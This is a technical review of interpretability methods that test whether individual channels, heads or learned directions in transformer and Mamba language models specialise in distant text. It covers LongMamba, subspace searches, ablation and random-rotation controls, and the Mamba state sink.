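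The researchers chose the cut-offs by trying 11 values on LongBench-E and keeping the best one for each model. The scores in the table come from the same benchmark, so they are somewhat optimistic. Tuning probably doesn't account for most of the gain, though. For Mamba2-1.3B, every cut-off they report between 10⁻⁵ and 0.075 gave an average score between 14.87 and 17.34, well above the original 8.21. The improvement on RULER, a separate set of long-text tasks, used a cut-off the researchers had already fixed. In a larger model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, the average on the related benchmark LongBench rose less, from 23.4 to 26.2.

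The stability across cut-offs helps the method but weakens the case for two natural kinds of channel. If local and global channels formed separate groups, we would expect similar models to have similar best cut-offs. But the best values for Mamba-1.4B and Mamba2-1.3B, which were trained on texts of the same length, differ by more than 28 orders of magnitude. Retention may well vary continuously across channels, with "global" marking the range in which skipping tokens happens to help.

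It is also unclear whether the choice of channels matters. Ye and colleagues compare LongMamba with DeciMamba, an earlier method that removes tokens from all channels, which scored 13.38 on Mamba-1.4B. They suggest that LongMamba does better because it treats local and global channels differently. But the two methods also differ in how they select tokens and in which layers they remove them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of channels. Varying the cut-off doesn't isolate it either, because even the strictest setting includes the slowest channels. A direct control would apply the same filtering to an equal number of randomly chosen channels, but neither the main experiments nor the appendices include one. If random channels gave much smaller gains, the slow channels would have a distinctive role in long-text tasks. They would still hold recent text too, so this result would be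 better evidence of what they can retain than of specialisation in distant text.

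## Directions and subspaces as the alternative unit

In the recurrent example with a slow and a fast channel, the specialist in distant text was the difference between the two channels. Researchers can search for combinations like this one instead of assuming that the unit is a channel or a head. The combinations they find depend on the search criterion.

### The most extreme ratio

Suppose a researcher wants to find the direction in a layer's activations that carries the most information about distant text relative to recent text. They take many texts, keep the last 50 tokens of each, swap everything before them, and record how the activation at the last token changes. The covariance matrix of these changes, C_d, describes how the activation varies with distant text. Its diagonal contains each channel's variance, and its other entries are the covariances between pairs of channels. Swapping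 only the last 50 tokens gives a second matrix, C_r, for recent text.

Along a direction w, the ratio of distant to recent variance is

ratio = (wᵀC_d w) / (wᵀC_r w)

Where this ratio is largest or smallest, its derivative is zero, which gives

C_d w = λ C_r w

where λ is the ratio itself. The solutions are generalised eigenvectors, and standard software can compute them. A single channel's ratio is just its diagonal entry in C_d divided by its diagonal entry in C_r. Channels are therefore the best specialists only if the eigenvectors with the most extreme λ lie close to the channel axes.

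In a two-channel example, C_r has 10s on the diagonal and 9s off the diagonal, and C_d has 5s on the diagonal and −4s off the diagonal.

| Direction | Variance from recent text | Variance from distant text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Channel 2 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 19 | 1 | 0.05 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 1 | 9 | 9 |

Each channel on its own responds mainly to recent text, but the difference between the two has nine times as much variance from distant text as from recent text. In an equivalent model with the stream rotated by 45 degrees, the channels would have distant-to-recent variance ratios of 0.05 and 9.

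The values of λ stay the same under any invertible change of basis, because the change in w cancels the change in the activations. The ratios for individual channels can change. The gap between the best channel's ratio and the largest λ therefore shows how much a channel-by-channel search misses.

The method needs a lot of text. With fewer samples than channels, some direction will have no recent variance in the sample, and its ratio will be infinite only because the sample is too small. Researchers should therefore find the eigenvectors on one set of texts and measure the ratios on another. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of C_r also helps, but then the result stays the same only under rotations. Yao and colleagues make the same point about probes (linear read-outs fitted to activations) that are trained with a penalty on large weights.

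### Principal components and singular vectors

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes only activations and returns perpendicular directions in order of variance, so it doesn't separate recent from distant text. In the example above, the total variance is 20 along (0.71, 0.71) and 10 along (0.71, −0.71). PCA finds both directions but ranks the distant-text one last, so a researcher who kept only the top component would discard the distant-text direction. If recent text contributed variances of 9 and 1 instead of 19 and 1, the total would be 10 in every direction and PCA would return arbitrary axes. In a real model, an outlier channel can also dominate the first component, whatever its function.

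*Beyond Components* looks for directions in weights instead. It decomposes each head's QK and OV products, biases included, into pairs of singular directions. For the OV product, each pair has one direction that the head reads and one that it writes. The paper then learns a number between 0 and 1 to scale each pair's contribution. Training pushes as many of these numbers as possible towards zero while keeping the predictions close to the original model's. The paper treats feed-forward matrices in the same way.

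A small share of the directions in GPT-2 small approximated the full model well on one task and poorly on another. With about 9% of the directions, the model reached an accuracy of 0.70 at completing sentences about who received an object, compared with 0.79 for the full model. On a task about comparing years, about 5% of the directions were kept, and the exact-match score was only 0.33.

The strongest direction in head 9.6 responds to the start of the text, and a head in layer 10 has a similar direction. These directions may be part of how attention sinks work. The direction that marks prominent names sometimes responds more strongly to their first mention. In one sentence, it gave 5.22 for the first "Kevin" and 2.07 for the second. None of these directions separates recent from distant text in general.

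Folding normalisation gains into the weights changes these singular directions, although a change of basis inside a head doesn't. Researchers who report them therefore need to say whether they folded in the gains.

### Searching for a named variable

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, search for a direction by its effect on the output. Their method, distributed alignment search, starts from a simple algorithm that the model might implement, with named intermediate variables. It then works as follows:

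1. Run the model on a base input and a source input, and rotate both activations with the same rotation.
2. Copy a few rotated coordinates from the source into the base, rotate back, and let the model finish.
3. Check whether the output matches what the algorithm would produce if its variable took the source's value.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the outputs match more often.

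The method returns a subspace for each variable and a score, the proportion of swaps with the right output.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that answers "true" only if two bits are both 1. Its two neurons hold the bits rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the neurons add up to more than 1.8. For the bits (0, 1), the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94. To change the first bit to 1, a researcher might replace neuron 1's value with 0.60, its value for the input (1, 1). The sum is then 1.54, so the network still answers "false", although both bits should now be 1. The replacement fails because neuron 1 also contains part of the second bit. Rotating the values back by 20 degrees gives coordinates that each hold one bit, and every replacement then gives the right answer.

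In a network trained to judge whether two pairs of items had the same relation, equal or unequal, the method found subspaces for the two pairs' relations with a score of 100%. It also scored 100% in a language model for a variable that recorded whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But Geiger and colleagues found that this second subspace could be split into representations of the two words, so the model had stored the words there rather than the relation between them. A perfect score therefore doesn't prove that a subspace represents the variable a researcher was looking for.

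The original method requires a manual search for the size of each subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this search with sizes learned during training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version of the method with an extra subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

None of these experiments tested information from far back in a text, but the method could do so directly. The variable could be a city name that appears 2,000 tokens back, and the base and source texts would differ only in that name. If swapping one stored channel worked as well as swapping the best learned direction, the channel would be a good unit for that piece of distant information.

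### Splitting the space without a hypothesis

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) uses only activations to find subspaces. It starts from the observation that many features exclude each other. For example, if the previous token is "the", it can't also be "of". In a subspace that holds only the previous token, activations should therefore cluster along a limited number of lines, and each activation should have a close neighbour. A subspace that mixes two unrelated variables contains many more combinations of values, so neighbours are further apart.

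One method learns a rotation, divides the rotated coordinates into blocks, and minimises the distance between each activation and its nearest neighbour within every block. When two blocks still share too much information, it merges them. In a toy model with 40 features in two groups of 20, it recovered the two subspaces almost perfectly.

Huang and Hahn tested subspaces in GPT-2 small using five pieces of information that earlier research had traced through the model, including the previous token at layer 4. They replaced one subspace at a time with its value from a text where that information was different, and measured how much the output changed. They summarised the effects with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if a single subspace accounts for nearly all of the effect. They consider scores above 0.6 satisfactory.

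| How the space was divided | Previous token | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of stored channels | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Random rotation | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| PCA, strongest directions in the smallest blocks | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| PCA, strongest directions in the largest blocks | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Clusters of sparse-autoencoder features | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Huang and Hahn's method | 0.89 | 0.71 |

(The average includes versions of each score that correct for the size and variance of the subspaces.)

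The stored channels did no better than a random rotation. If a single channel held the previous token, the block containing it would have nearly all the effect, so the low score is evidence against such a channel. The score doesn't rule out several specialised channels scattered over different blocks. The score for Huang and Hahn's method is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of several settings.

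Huang and Hahn interpreted each subspace by looking for texts with similar activations in it. At layer 4, separate subspaces encoded the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. The previous-token subspace specialises in very recent text. The topic subspace draws on a wider context, but they didn't measure how far back it reaches. The meanings were mostly consistent across texts, although some small subspaces had no clear interpretation. The method starts from blocks of at least 32 dimensions, so it can't isolate a variable that occupies only one or two.

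A test on Qwen2.5-1.5B comes closer to separating local information from information that attention has moved from other positions. The prompts stated something false, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and later asked the model to complete the same statement. The model could copy "Literature" from the context or recall "Physics" from training. At layer 11, disrupting one 256-dimensional subspace stopped recall and left copying intact, while a 64-dimensional subspace mattered only for copying. The 256-dimensional subspace contained knowledge about the current name or phrase, and a third subspace contained knowledge that attention had moved from other positions. Huang and Hahn caution that the mechanisms behind these answers are unknown.

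### Bottlenecks in Mamba

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report that a few subspaces limit Mamba's performance. They identified layer 20 of the 24-layer Mamba-130M as the bottleneck, selected 668 "subspaces" there whose activity varied strongly across inputs, and multiplied most of them by 5 or 2. Performance rose by an average of 8.27% across seven recurrent models and six benchmarks.

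These subspaces are single channels, since they are numbered from 0 to 767 and the researchers switch them off one by one. They are probably residual stream channels rather than the recurrent channels, which have their own decay rates, because Mamba-130M has 768 residual channels and twice as many recurrent ones. The selection includes 87% of the channels, so it is hard to call it a narrow bottleneck.

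The control results are inconsistent. Amplifying the selected channels left accuracy on an instruction-following benchmark unchanged at 72.5%, while amplifying random ones lowered it to 67.0%. Yet elsewhere in the paper, Mohan and colleagues report a 17.5% gain on the same benchmark. Switching off the selected group raised next-token accuracy from 63.5% to 78.0%, although 435 of its channels had each lowered accuracy by at least 2% when switched off alone. Since both amplifying and removing the group can help, the results don't show what information it carries. They are stronger evidence that layer 20 is unusually sensitive to rescaling than they are for any claim about subspaces.

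The study also reports that information about token position correlates at 0.65 with learned features, and locates it in units 128, 256, 384, 512 and 640. It would be strange for training to produce such regular spacing, which may be an artifact of the analysis.

### One position channel or a position subspace

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, make the best-known claim that a single residual channel handles position. They wanted to correct language models' tendency to overlook information in the middle of a long text. They averaged activations over 2,000 random strings and looked for channels whose values rose or fell steadily with position. They then tried rescaling each of the ten smoothest channels and chose the one that most improved retrieval on 100 calibration examples.

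In Mistral-7B this was channel 213. Subtracting 0.3 from it in layers 15 to 20, at the tokens of one entry in a list, greatly increased the model's attention to that entry. Preventing tokens from attending to earlier text changed the channel's values a lot, while changing the tokens' position numbers had little effect. The position signal therefore comes mostly from how much text a token can attend to, not from rotary encoding.

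Rescaling one channel for only the last token's attention in the middle layers raised Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on questions about 20 documents from 31.3% to 40.6%. On a retrieval task, Gemma-7B's average rose from 82.3% to 97.5%, but Llama-2-13B's fell from 71.0% to 53.9%. The chosen channel was number 2,393 in both Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, but Vicuna is fine-tuned from Llama and so shares its axes.

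This is good evidence that changing one channel can shift where a model attends. It is compatible with the position subspace that Huang and Hahn found in a different model. Suppose a position signal lies along a direction p. The average value of channel *k* is then the signal multiplied by the *k*th entry of p, so every channel with a sizeable entry will rise or fall steadily with position. Yu and colleagues usually found dozens or hundreds of roughly steady channels, as we would expect if the signal lay along a direction or subspace that is off the axes. If channel 213 had an entry of 0.3, setting it to zero would remove only 9% of the signal along p, although the effect on attention could be larger if heads weight that channel heavily.

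Rescaling two channels worked less well than rescaling one in all five models that Yu and colleagues tested. Rescaling the second channel may have done more harm than good because it also changed everything else that channel carries, so the result doesn't establish that position is concentrated in a single channel. They searched channels because a low-dimensional position subspace seemed hard to find, and didn't compare their channel with a direction. Their data would allow this comparison, because the average activation at each position traces a curve, and PCA on that curve would give the position subspace.

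A perfect position channel would mark how early a token appears in the text, which heads could use to decide where to attend. It would not specialise in distant text, because it would not carry that text's content.

### When the search itself misleads

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping the activations in a subspace can activate a normally dormant pathway and so make a model behave as if a feature had changed. The expected change in behaviour is therefore not enough to show that the model normally uses that subspace to represent the feature.

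A three-channel example shows how. A feature of strength x produces the activation (x, 0, x), and the output is twice channel 2 plus channel 3. Channel 1 doesn't affect the output and channel 2 is always zero, so the feature affects the output only through channel 3. Suppose we take a text with x = 0 and replace its component along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) with the component from a text with x = 1. The activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the output becomes 1, as if the feature were present. The swap picks up the feature's value from channel 1 and changes the output by making channel 2 nonzero, which never happens in normal use.

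Makelov and colleagues explore what further evidence would make subspace swaps trustworthy, and don't conclude that the swaps are useless. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They also argued that the illusions seen in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces.

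In the same three-channel example, the model writes the feature along (0.71, 0, 0.71). This direction is a natural answer to where the feature lies, yet it includes the unread channel 1. A direction can therefore include an unread channel without being misleading. A better check is to remove the unread part and swap again. For this direction, that leaves channel 3, and the swap still works. For the misleading direction, it leaves channel 2, which is zero in both texts, so the swap does nothing.

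A search with many free parameters can also fit structure that isn't there. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) places distributed alignment search among methods that first choose an algorithm and then look for it in the activations. A full rotation of 4,096 channels has about 8.4 million free parameters, so a high score on the training examples is weak evidence that the model uses the chosen algorithm. Testing on new inputs, the usual remedy, solves only part of the problem, because a dormant pathway can work on new inputs too. Researchers also need to run the same search where the structure should be absent, for example in a model with random weights.

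In Oskin's study of concept directions, the output of attention in 12-layer models stayed nearly perpendicular to the directions that the final matrix reads, which could easily happen by chance in a large space. To test whether this mattered, Oskin rotated each head's values by 10 degrees towards those directions. This did 64 times as much damage as a random rotation of the same size. When each token kept its own rotated value instead of averaging over earlier tokens, the ratio fell to 1.05. These results are much stronger evidence than the angle alone that information from earlier tokens needs to stay in a separate subspace.

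"Direction" can mean the direction in which a signal moves the activation or the direction a later layer uses to read that signal, and the two can differ. Suppose recent text pushes the activation along (1, 0) and distant text pushes it along (0.6, 0.8). To read distant text without interference from recent text, a later layer needs weights of (0, 1). Channel 2 therefore responds only to distant text, but silencing it would leave the part of the distant signal that is in channel 1. A generalised eigenvector gives the direction for reading, so adding a multiple of it to the activation would not have the same effect as more distant text.

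Yao and colleagues show that these two kinds of direction change differently when the basis changes. The cosine between them is well defined only where the permitted changes of basis preserve angles, as they do in the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm but not for queries and keys. Any invertible change of basis preserves whether one subspace contains another and how many dimensions they share.

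Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained set of weights are facts about the model people use. But they argue that these facts describe only that set of weights until researchers show that they recur across random seeds and training runs.

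## Tests for a claim that a channel or head specialises

A claim that a channel or head specialises in distant text can be wrong in several independent ways, so no single experiment can establish it. Each test in the table rules out one of these errors. A claim that fails a test may only need rewording, for example to refer to a direction instead of a channel.

| Test | What it rules out |
|---|---|
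| 1. Name the unit and the changes of basis the model allows | The score reflects how the weights happen to be written down |
| 2. Compare the channels with randomly rotated axes | Any set of axes would contain specialists this good |
| 3. Ablate the unit, then matched random sets | Any damage of this size would do as much harm |
| 4. Move the needed information nearer or further away | The unit matters equally at every distance |
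| 5. Try a rival unit | Another unit explains the effect as well or better |
| 6. Select the units with another detector | The finding depends on how the researcher picked the unit |

An invented example shows how the tests fit together. Suppose a model with RMSNorm has 1,000 residual channels. At one layer, a researcher measures each channel's variance when only the distant text changes and divides it by the variance when only the recent text changes. The ratio is 2.0 for channel 17 and about 0.2 for every other channel, so the researcher concludes that channel 17 specialises in distant text.

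### Name the unit and the allowed changes of basis

The first test, which can be done on paper, is to state which vector the unit belongs to and list the changes to the weights that leave every output the same. McCann's list for the bracket transformers, drawn up before comparing them, includes renumbering heads and neurons, rotating the coordinates inside each head, rescaling each neuron and rotating the residual stream. The list depends on the architecture. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that image networks with a ReLU after each residual addition allow only reordering and rescaling of channels.

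If a score changes under one of the listed changes, it partly reflects the particular weights rather than the function they compute. For example, researchers often rank heads by the size of the loss gradient with respect to each head's weights, treating large gradients as a sign of importance. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that this ranking can change while the model's function stays the same.

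Multiplying a head's queries by *c* and dividing its keys by *c* leaves all its attention scores unchanged. But the gradient for the query weights shrinks by a factor of *c*, and the gradient for the key weights grows by the same factor. If the squared lengths of the two gradients were originally *a* and *b*, the head's combined score becomes

score = √(*a*/*c*² + *b* × *c*²)

Suppose head 1 has *a* = *b* = 9 and head 2 has *a* = *b* = 1. Their scores are 4.24 and 1.41, so head 1 ranks first. Setting *c* = 5 for head 2 alone raises its score to 5.00 and moves it ahead of head 1, although both heads still do exactly what they did before. Kim proves that rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads, as long as none of these gradients is zero.

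Kim then rescaled heads in trained text classifiers, checked that the predictions stayed the same, and ranked the heads again. In the median of 66 comparisons, only one of the top three heads stayed in the top three. Kim also pruned the 15% of heads with the lowest scores. For one sentiment classifier, the rankings before and after rescaling disagreed on only four of the 22 heads to prune. Accuracy was 50.92%, near chance, after pruning by the original ranking and 94.84% after pruning by the ranking from the rescaled model. A ranking therefore isn't reliable just because nobody has rescaled the model.

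Most of these rescalings were larger than the imbalances in ordinary models. In the eight public models that Kim checked, factors between 0.84 and 1.08 balanced the paired weights. But even the mildest rescaling in the experiments changed some head choices. Two kinds of score picked the same top three heads in all 66 comparisons. One measures the effect of ablating each head, and the other multiplies each gradient's size by the size of the weights, which cancels the factors of *c*. Stability is only a minimum requirement, because a ranking can be the same in every equivalent copy and still lead to pruning the wrong heads.

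In the invented model, any rotation of the residual stream is allowed, and most rotations would change channel 17's ratio. So the researcher needs evidence that training placed the distant signal on channel 17's axis.

### Compare the channels with rotated axes

The random-rotation control provides that evidence:

1. Record activations on many texts and compute the specialisation score of every channel. Keep the highest score, or the number of channels above a threshold chosen in advance.
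2. Multiply all the recorded activations by one random rotation, and compute the same scores for the new coordinates.
3. Repeat with many rotations, and see where the original result falls in the spread.

The test has to compare the best channel with the best rotated axis rather than an average one, because the best of 1,000 axes will look special by chance. The rotations should also come from the list in the first test. For example, a test of single coordinates inside a head with rotary encoding should rotate each plane separately.

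According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), the smallest p-value that *B* random draws can give is 1/(*B* + 1), so at least 20 rotations are needed to get below 0.05. The paper also recommends other comparisons, such as with models that have random weights. In the paper's demonstration, a simple probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews with some accuracy from the activations of an untrained BERT. Unlike a rotation, which tests whether a finding depends on the axes, a comparison with an untrained model tests whether it depends on training.

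The comparison of units with random directions comes from research on image networks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that the images that most activated a random direction looked as meaningful as those that most activated a single unit. *Network Dissection* (2017) replaced this visual judgement with a count of how many labelled visual concepts matched a unit. In a layer of AlexNet, the count fell as the researchers rotated the activations further from the original axes.

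*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the experiment on layers with and without an activation function. When the layer had no activation function, rotation did not reduce the interpretability of single units in two networks. The control can therefore detect arbitrary axes as well as special ones, although these networks had far fewer interpretable units even before rotation.

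De Varda and colleagues studied 12 language models, three of them Mamba models, using ten random rotations per comparison. They scored the matches on new sentences, which kept chance matches from inflating the result. They also left out the first token because its huge activations had inflated it. The models' own axes had a small advantage over the rotated ones, and most of it came from training. Across five sizes of Pythia, the average gap in correlation was 0.003 before training (not significant) and 0.014 at the end.

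Outlier channels can also distort a comparison between the original channels and randomly rotated axes. If one of 1,000 channels has 100 times the standard deviation of the others, it supplies about 91% of the variance along a typical random direction. Nearly all the rotated axes then get about the same score as the outlier. Researchers should repeat the comparison without such channels.

Some units pass this kind of test. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) found that neurons in trained feed-forward networks were specialised far more often than neurons with randomly oriented weights, of which at most 0.000025% qualified at the main threshold. This baseline is easy to beat because a random direction in dozens of dimensions rarely lies close to any axis, but the result does show that training oriented the neurons.

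The control is faulty if it rotates a direction but not the activations. Suppose a researcher finds that the direction (0.6, 0.8) reads off a feature, so that the activation (6, 8) gives a reading of 10. Turning only the direction by 90 degrees gives (−0.8, 0.6), and the reading drops to 0. The reading would also drop to 0 for a feature exactly along channel 1, with direction (1, 0) and activation (10, 0). In both cases the researcher has replaced a direction that reads off the feature with an arbitrary one, so the drop is not evidence about whether the model's axes are special.

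Rotating the activation as well gives (−8, 6), and the reading is 10 again. A valid control therefore has to rotate the activations and then repeat the search for the best single coordinate, because that search depends on the axes.

In the invented model, the researcher tries 99 random rotations. The best axis in each rotation has a ratio between 0.24 and 0.30, compared with 2.0 for channel 17, so the p-value is 0.01. Training has put an unusually large share of the distant signal on this channel.

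### Ablate the unit, then others like it

An ablation test should compare the chosen units with many random sets of the same size from the same layers. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) shows why one random set isn't enough. In an image model, ablating 140 channels that were sensitive to a visual illusion reduced a measure of the model's response to the illusion by 43.8%. Across 500 random sets of 140 channels from the same layer, the average reduction was 4.7%, with a 95% range from a 28.2% reduction to a 21.4% increase. The chosen channels' effect was still unusually large (p = 0.008), but comparing it with a single random set could have made it look much larger or smaller than it was.

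Bayram compared knocking out retrieval heads with knocking out the same number of random heads, but LongMamba filtered slow channels without a comparable control. Even matching controls by size and layer may not be enough if the chosen units are unusually active, because removing them disturbs the model more than removing the controls.

Researchers sometimes estimate the effect of an ablation from gradients instead of performing it, to save computing time. In McCann's bracket transformers, a common gradient estimate correlated negatively with the measured effects in three of five models. In one Pythia-70m model, the correlation was 0.05. Averaging the gradient over 32 steps between the normal and the ablated activation raised that correlation to 0.98.

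When the researcher replaces channel 17 in the invented model with its average value, recall of a name from 2,000 tokens back falls from 96% to 82%. Disturbing any of 99 other channels in the layer by the same amount never lowers recall below 95%. Channel 17 therefore matters for this task, and replacing it lowers recall more than a disturbance of that size usually does.

### Move the needed information

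If every test question depends on a name far back in the text, a head that copies names from any distance will look like a specialist in distant text. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing only the name's position, while keeping the question, the name itself and the total length of the text the same. A distant-text specialist should matter more as the distance grows. If the model answers almost everything correctly, the probability it assigns to the right answer is a better measure than accuracy, because accuracy can stay near 100% while that probability falls substantially.

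Making the whole text longer is not an equivalent test, because it moves the passphrase further back but also adds tokens that could draw the heads' attention away from it. When Bayram removed slow coordinates from the same 30 heads of Qwen2.5-7B, recall fell to 0.28 with 4,096 tokens of text and to 0.22 with 8,192. The difference between these results is small and comes from one random seed.

For the invented model, the researcher moves the name within a text of fixed length:

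| Distance to the name | Normal recall | Recall without channel 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 97% | 96% |
| 500 tokens | 96% | 91% |
| 2,000 tokens | 96% | 82% |

The loss grows from 1 to 14 percentage points. If it had been 14 points at every distance, the researcher could have said only that channel 17 helps the model recall names.

### Try a rival unit

A unit can pass all these tests and still be only part of the best description. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) has a useful design for choosing between a head and a direction inside it. In one head of Pythia-1B, the method finds a direction among the head's 256 values that controls grammatical agreement, then compares three ablations:

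- overwrite all 256 values with their averages;
- overwrite only the component along the direction;
- overwrite everything except that component.

If the second ablation does as much harm as the first and the third does almost none, the direction is the better unit for this task. If the second and third both do substantial harm, the direction captures only part of what the head contributes. Because the direction comes from a search, researchers also have to check that it doesn't work through a normally dormant pathway.

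A test can also compare sets of single neurons with a direction, as *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) does in Arabic language models. In one model, the neurons selected for the Rabat dialect accounted for much of the direction that steers the model towards that dialect, but random sets of the same size accounted for nearly as much. The neurons for the Cairo and Beirut dialects accounted for clearly more than random sets did. Even the best neuron sets accounted for less than half of a dialect's direction, and steering with neurons worked less well than steering with the direction.

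In the invented model, the researcher searches for the direction with the highest ratio and finds one at 5.2. Its entry for channel 17 is 0.6, so that channel carries 0.6² = 36% of the signal along the direction, and the other 999 channels carry 64%. At 2,000 tokens, recall is 82% without channel 17, 55% without the part in the other channels, and 4% without the whole direction. The direction is the better unit, although no other channel contributes nearly as much to it as channel 17.

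### Select the units with another detector

Every list of specialised units depends on a detector, the rule used to select them. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares two detectors of neurons that specialise in one human language. It intervenes separately on the neurons that both detectors selected and on those that only one selected. The shared neurons had the most language-specific effects, followed by those that only the paper's own detector selected. Testing these groups separately is more informative than comparing the two full lists, because a few shared neurons could account for the effects of both lists.

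Changing the detector can also change the conclusion. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for Chinese and English units in 17 models. Ablating the Chinese units selectively harmed Chinese in every model, but ablating the English units selectively harmed English in only five. The results also depended on whether units were ranked by their activity alone or by their activity multiplied by its gradient. The only conclusion that held under both rankings was that most models have some language-specific structure in particular units. Bayram also used two detectors to find retrieval heads, and the two sets of heads overlapped by less than half, although the dependence on slow coordinates appeared with both.

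The researcher with the invented model therefore ranks the channels again, this time by how much the answer changes when one channel's value is replaced with its value from a text with a different name. Channel 17 comes first again, so its top rank doesn't depend on using the variance ratio. But the researcher now has to claim that the distant signal lies along a direction to which channel 17 contributes more than any other channel.

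### The Mamba state sink

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, ran several of these tests on recurrent models, and their results complicate the usual way of labelling units. They studied the number that controls both writing and decay in Mamba, which they call the gate. It is unusually high at boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the marker that opens a text, a pattern they named the state sink by analogy with attention sinks. Mamba-1, the first version of Mamba, has one gate per channel, and Mamba-2 has one per head.

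The probe compared each unit's gate at four types of token with its gate at other tokens. A unit counted as an opening specialist if only the opening marker raised its gate above a fixed threshold. The next test silenced all the specialists' outputs and measured how much the loss rose on the first eight tokens of a text. The channels that the probe picked clearly matter. In the Mamba-1 model with 130 million parameters, silencing them raised the loss by 3.76 nats more than silencing the same number of random channels. With 2.8 billion parameters, the difference was 2.13 nats on the same collection of texts.

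For Mamba-2, they also built a second set of equal size from the heads with the strongest activations. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, each set had 254 heads, and the two sets shared 13, about as many as two random sets of that size would share from the model's 5,120 heads. The table shows how much more silencing each set raised the loss, in nats, than silencing random sets of the same size did. Negative numbers mean that silencing the set did less harm than silencing random heads.

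| Heads silenced | 1.3B, text openings | 1.3B, line breaks | 2.7B, text openings | 2.7B, line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening specialists | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Rival set | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Only the heads in both sets | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| Specialists without the shared heads | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Rival set without the shared heads | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

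The nearly disjoint rival set did at least as much harm as the specialists in every column, so the probe didn't identify a unique set of important heads. The evidence that two separate sets can each matter is weaker. When the shared heads were excluded, both sets did more harm than random heads only for line breaks in the larger model. In the other three columns, excluding the 11 or 13 shared heads left one of the sets no more harmful than random heads.

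Jiang and Zhang also tested heads whose gates respond to exactly two of the four types of token. As a group, these heads respond to the opening marker and to line breaks in almost the same way, with a cosine of 0.89 to 0.90. But random heads matched for number and layer reached 0.82 to 0.86, so most of the similarity isn't specific to these heads. Silencing them didn't reproduce the specialists' effects. In one test on line breaks, compared with silencing random heads, silencing these heads did 5.79 nats less harm and silencing the specialists did 7.42 nats more.

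The probe picks heads by how their gates respond to boundary tokens. If that response produces the effect, changing the gates should matter. In the two Mamba-2 models, changing them altered the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the same heads' output altered it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The heads are important, but mostly not because of the gate signal that the probe used to find them.

In Mamba-2, the gate intervention removed or evened out only the part of the gate that depends on the token and left a learned constant in place, so the heads could still write to memory and let it decay. In Mamba-1, a stronger intervention set the whole gate to zero and raised the loss by 3.02 nats in the 130-million-parameter model. The Mamba-2 result therefore shows that the gate's changes from token to token matter little for these predictions, but not that decay is unimportant.

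The specialists also matter for retrieval. Jiang and Zhang hid a needle at three depths in texts of 1,024 tokens, with ten trials at each depth. Mamba-1 2.8B and Mamba-2 2.7B each succeeded in all 30 trials, but in none after the researchers silenced the specialists. Silencing one random set of equal size left all 30 successful. As a stricter control, they silenced units that were not specialists but had strong gate activity. This had no effect in Mamba-2, but reduced successes to zero in Mamba-1. The Mamba-1 result is therefore not specific to the specialists, and suggests that retrieval in that model also depends on more than one set of channels.

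The collapse also does not show that either set specialises in distant text, because retrieval failed at every depth, including the shallowest, where the needle was only about 150 tokens from the end.

Jiang and Zhang compared their probe's specialists with the top 10% of units on each of four other measures of sink units. They calculated overlap as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Before running the main experiments, they had predicted an overlap above 0.4 for at least three of the measures. The overlaps were only 0.07 to 0.15, and chance would give about 0.05. One of the four was LongMamba's measure of how much memory survives, so even two detectors based on how Mamba retains information can pick mostly different units.
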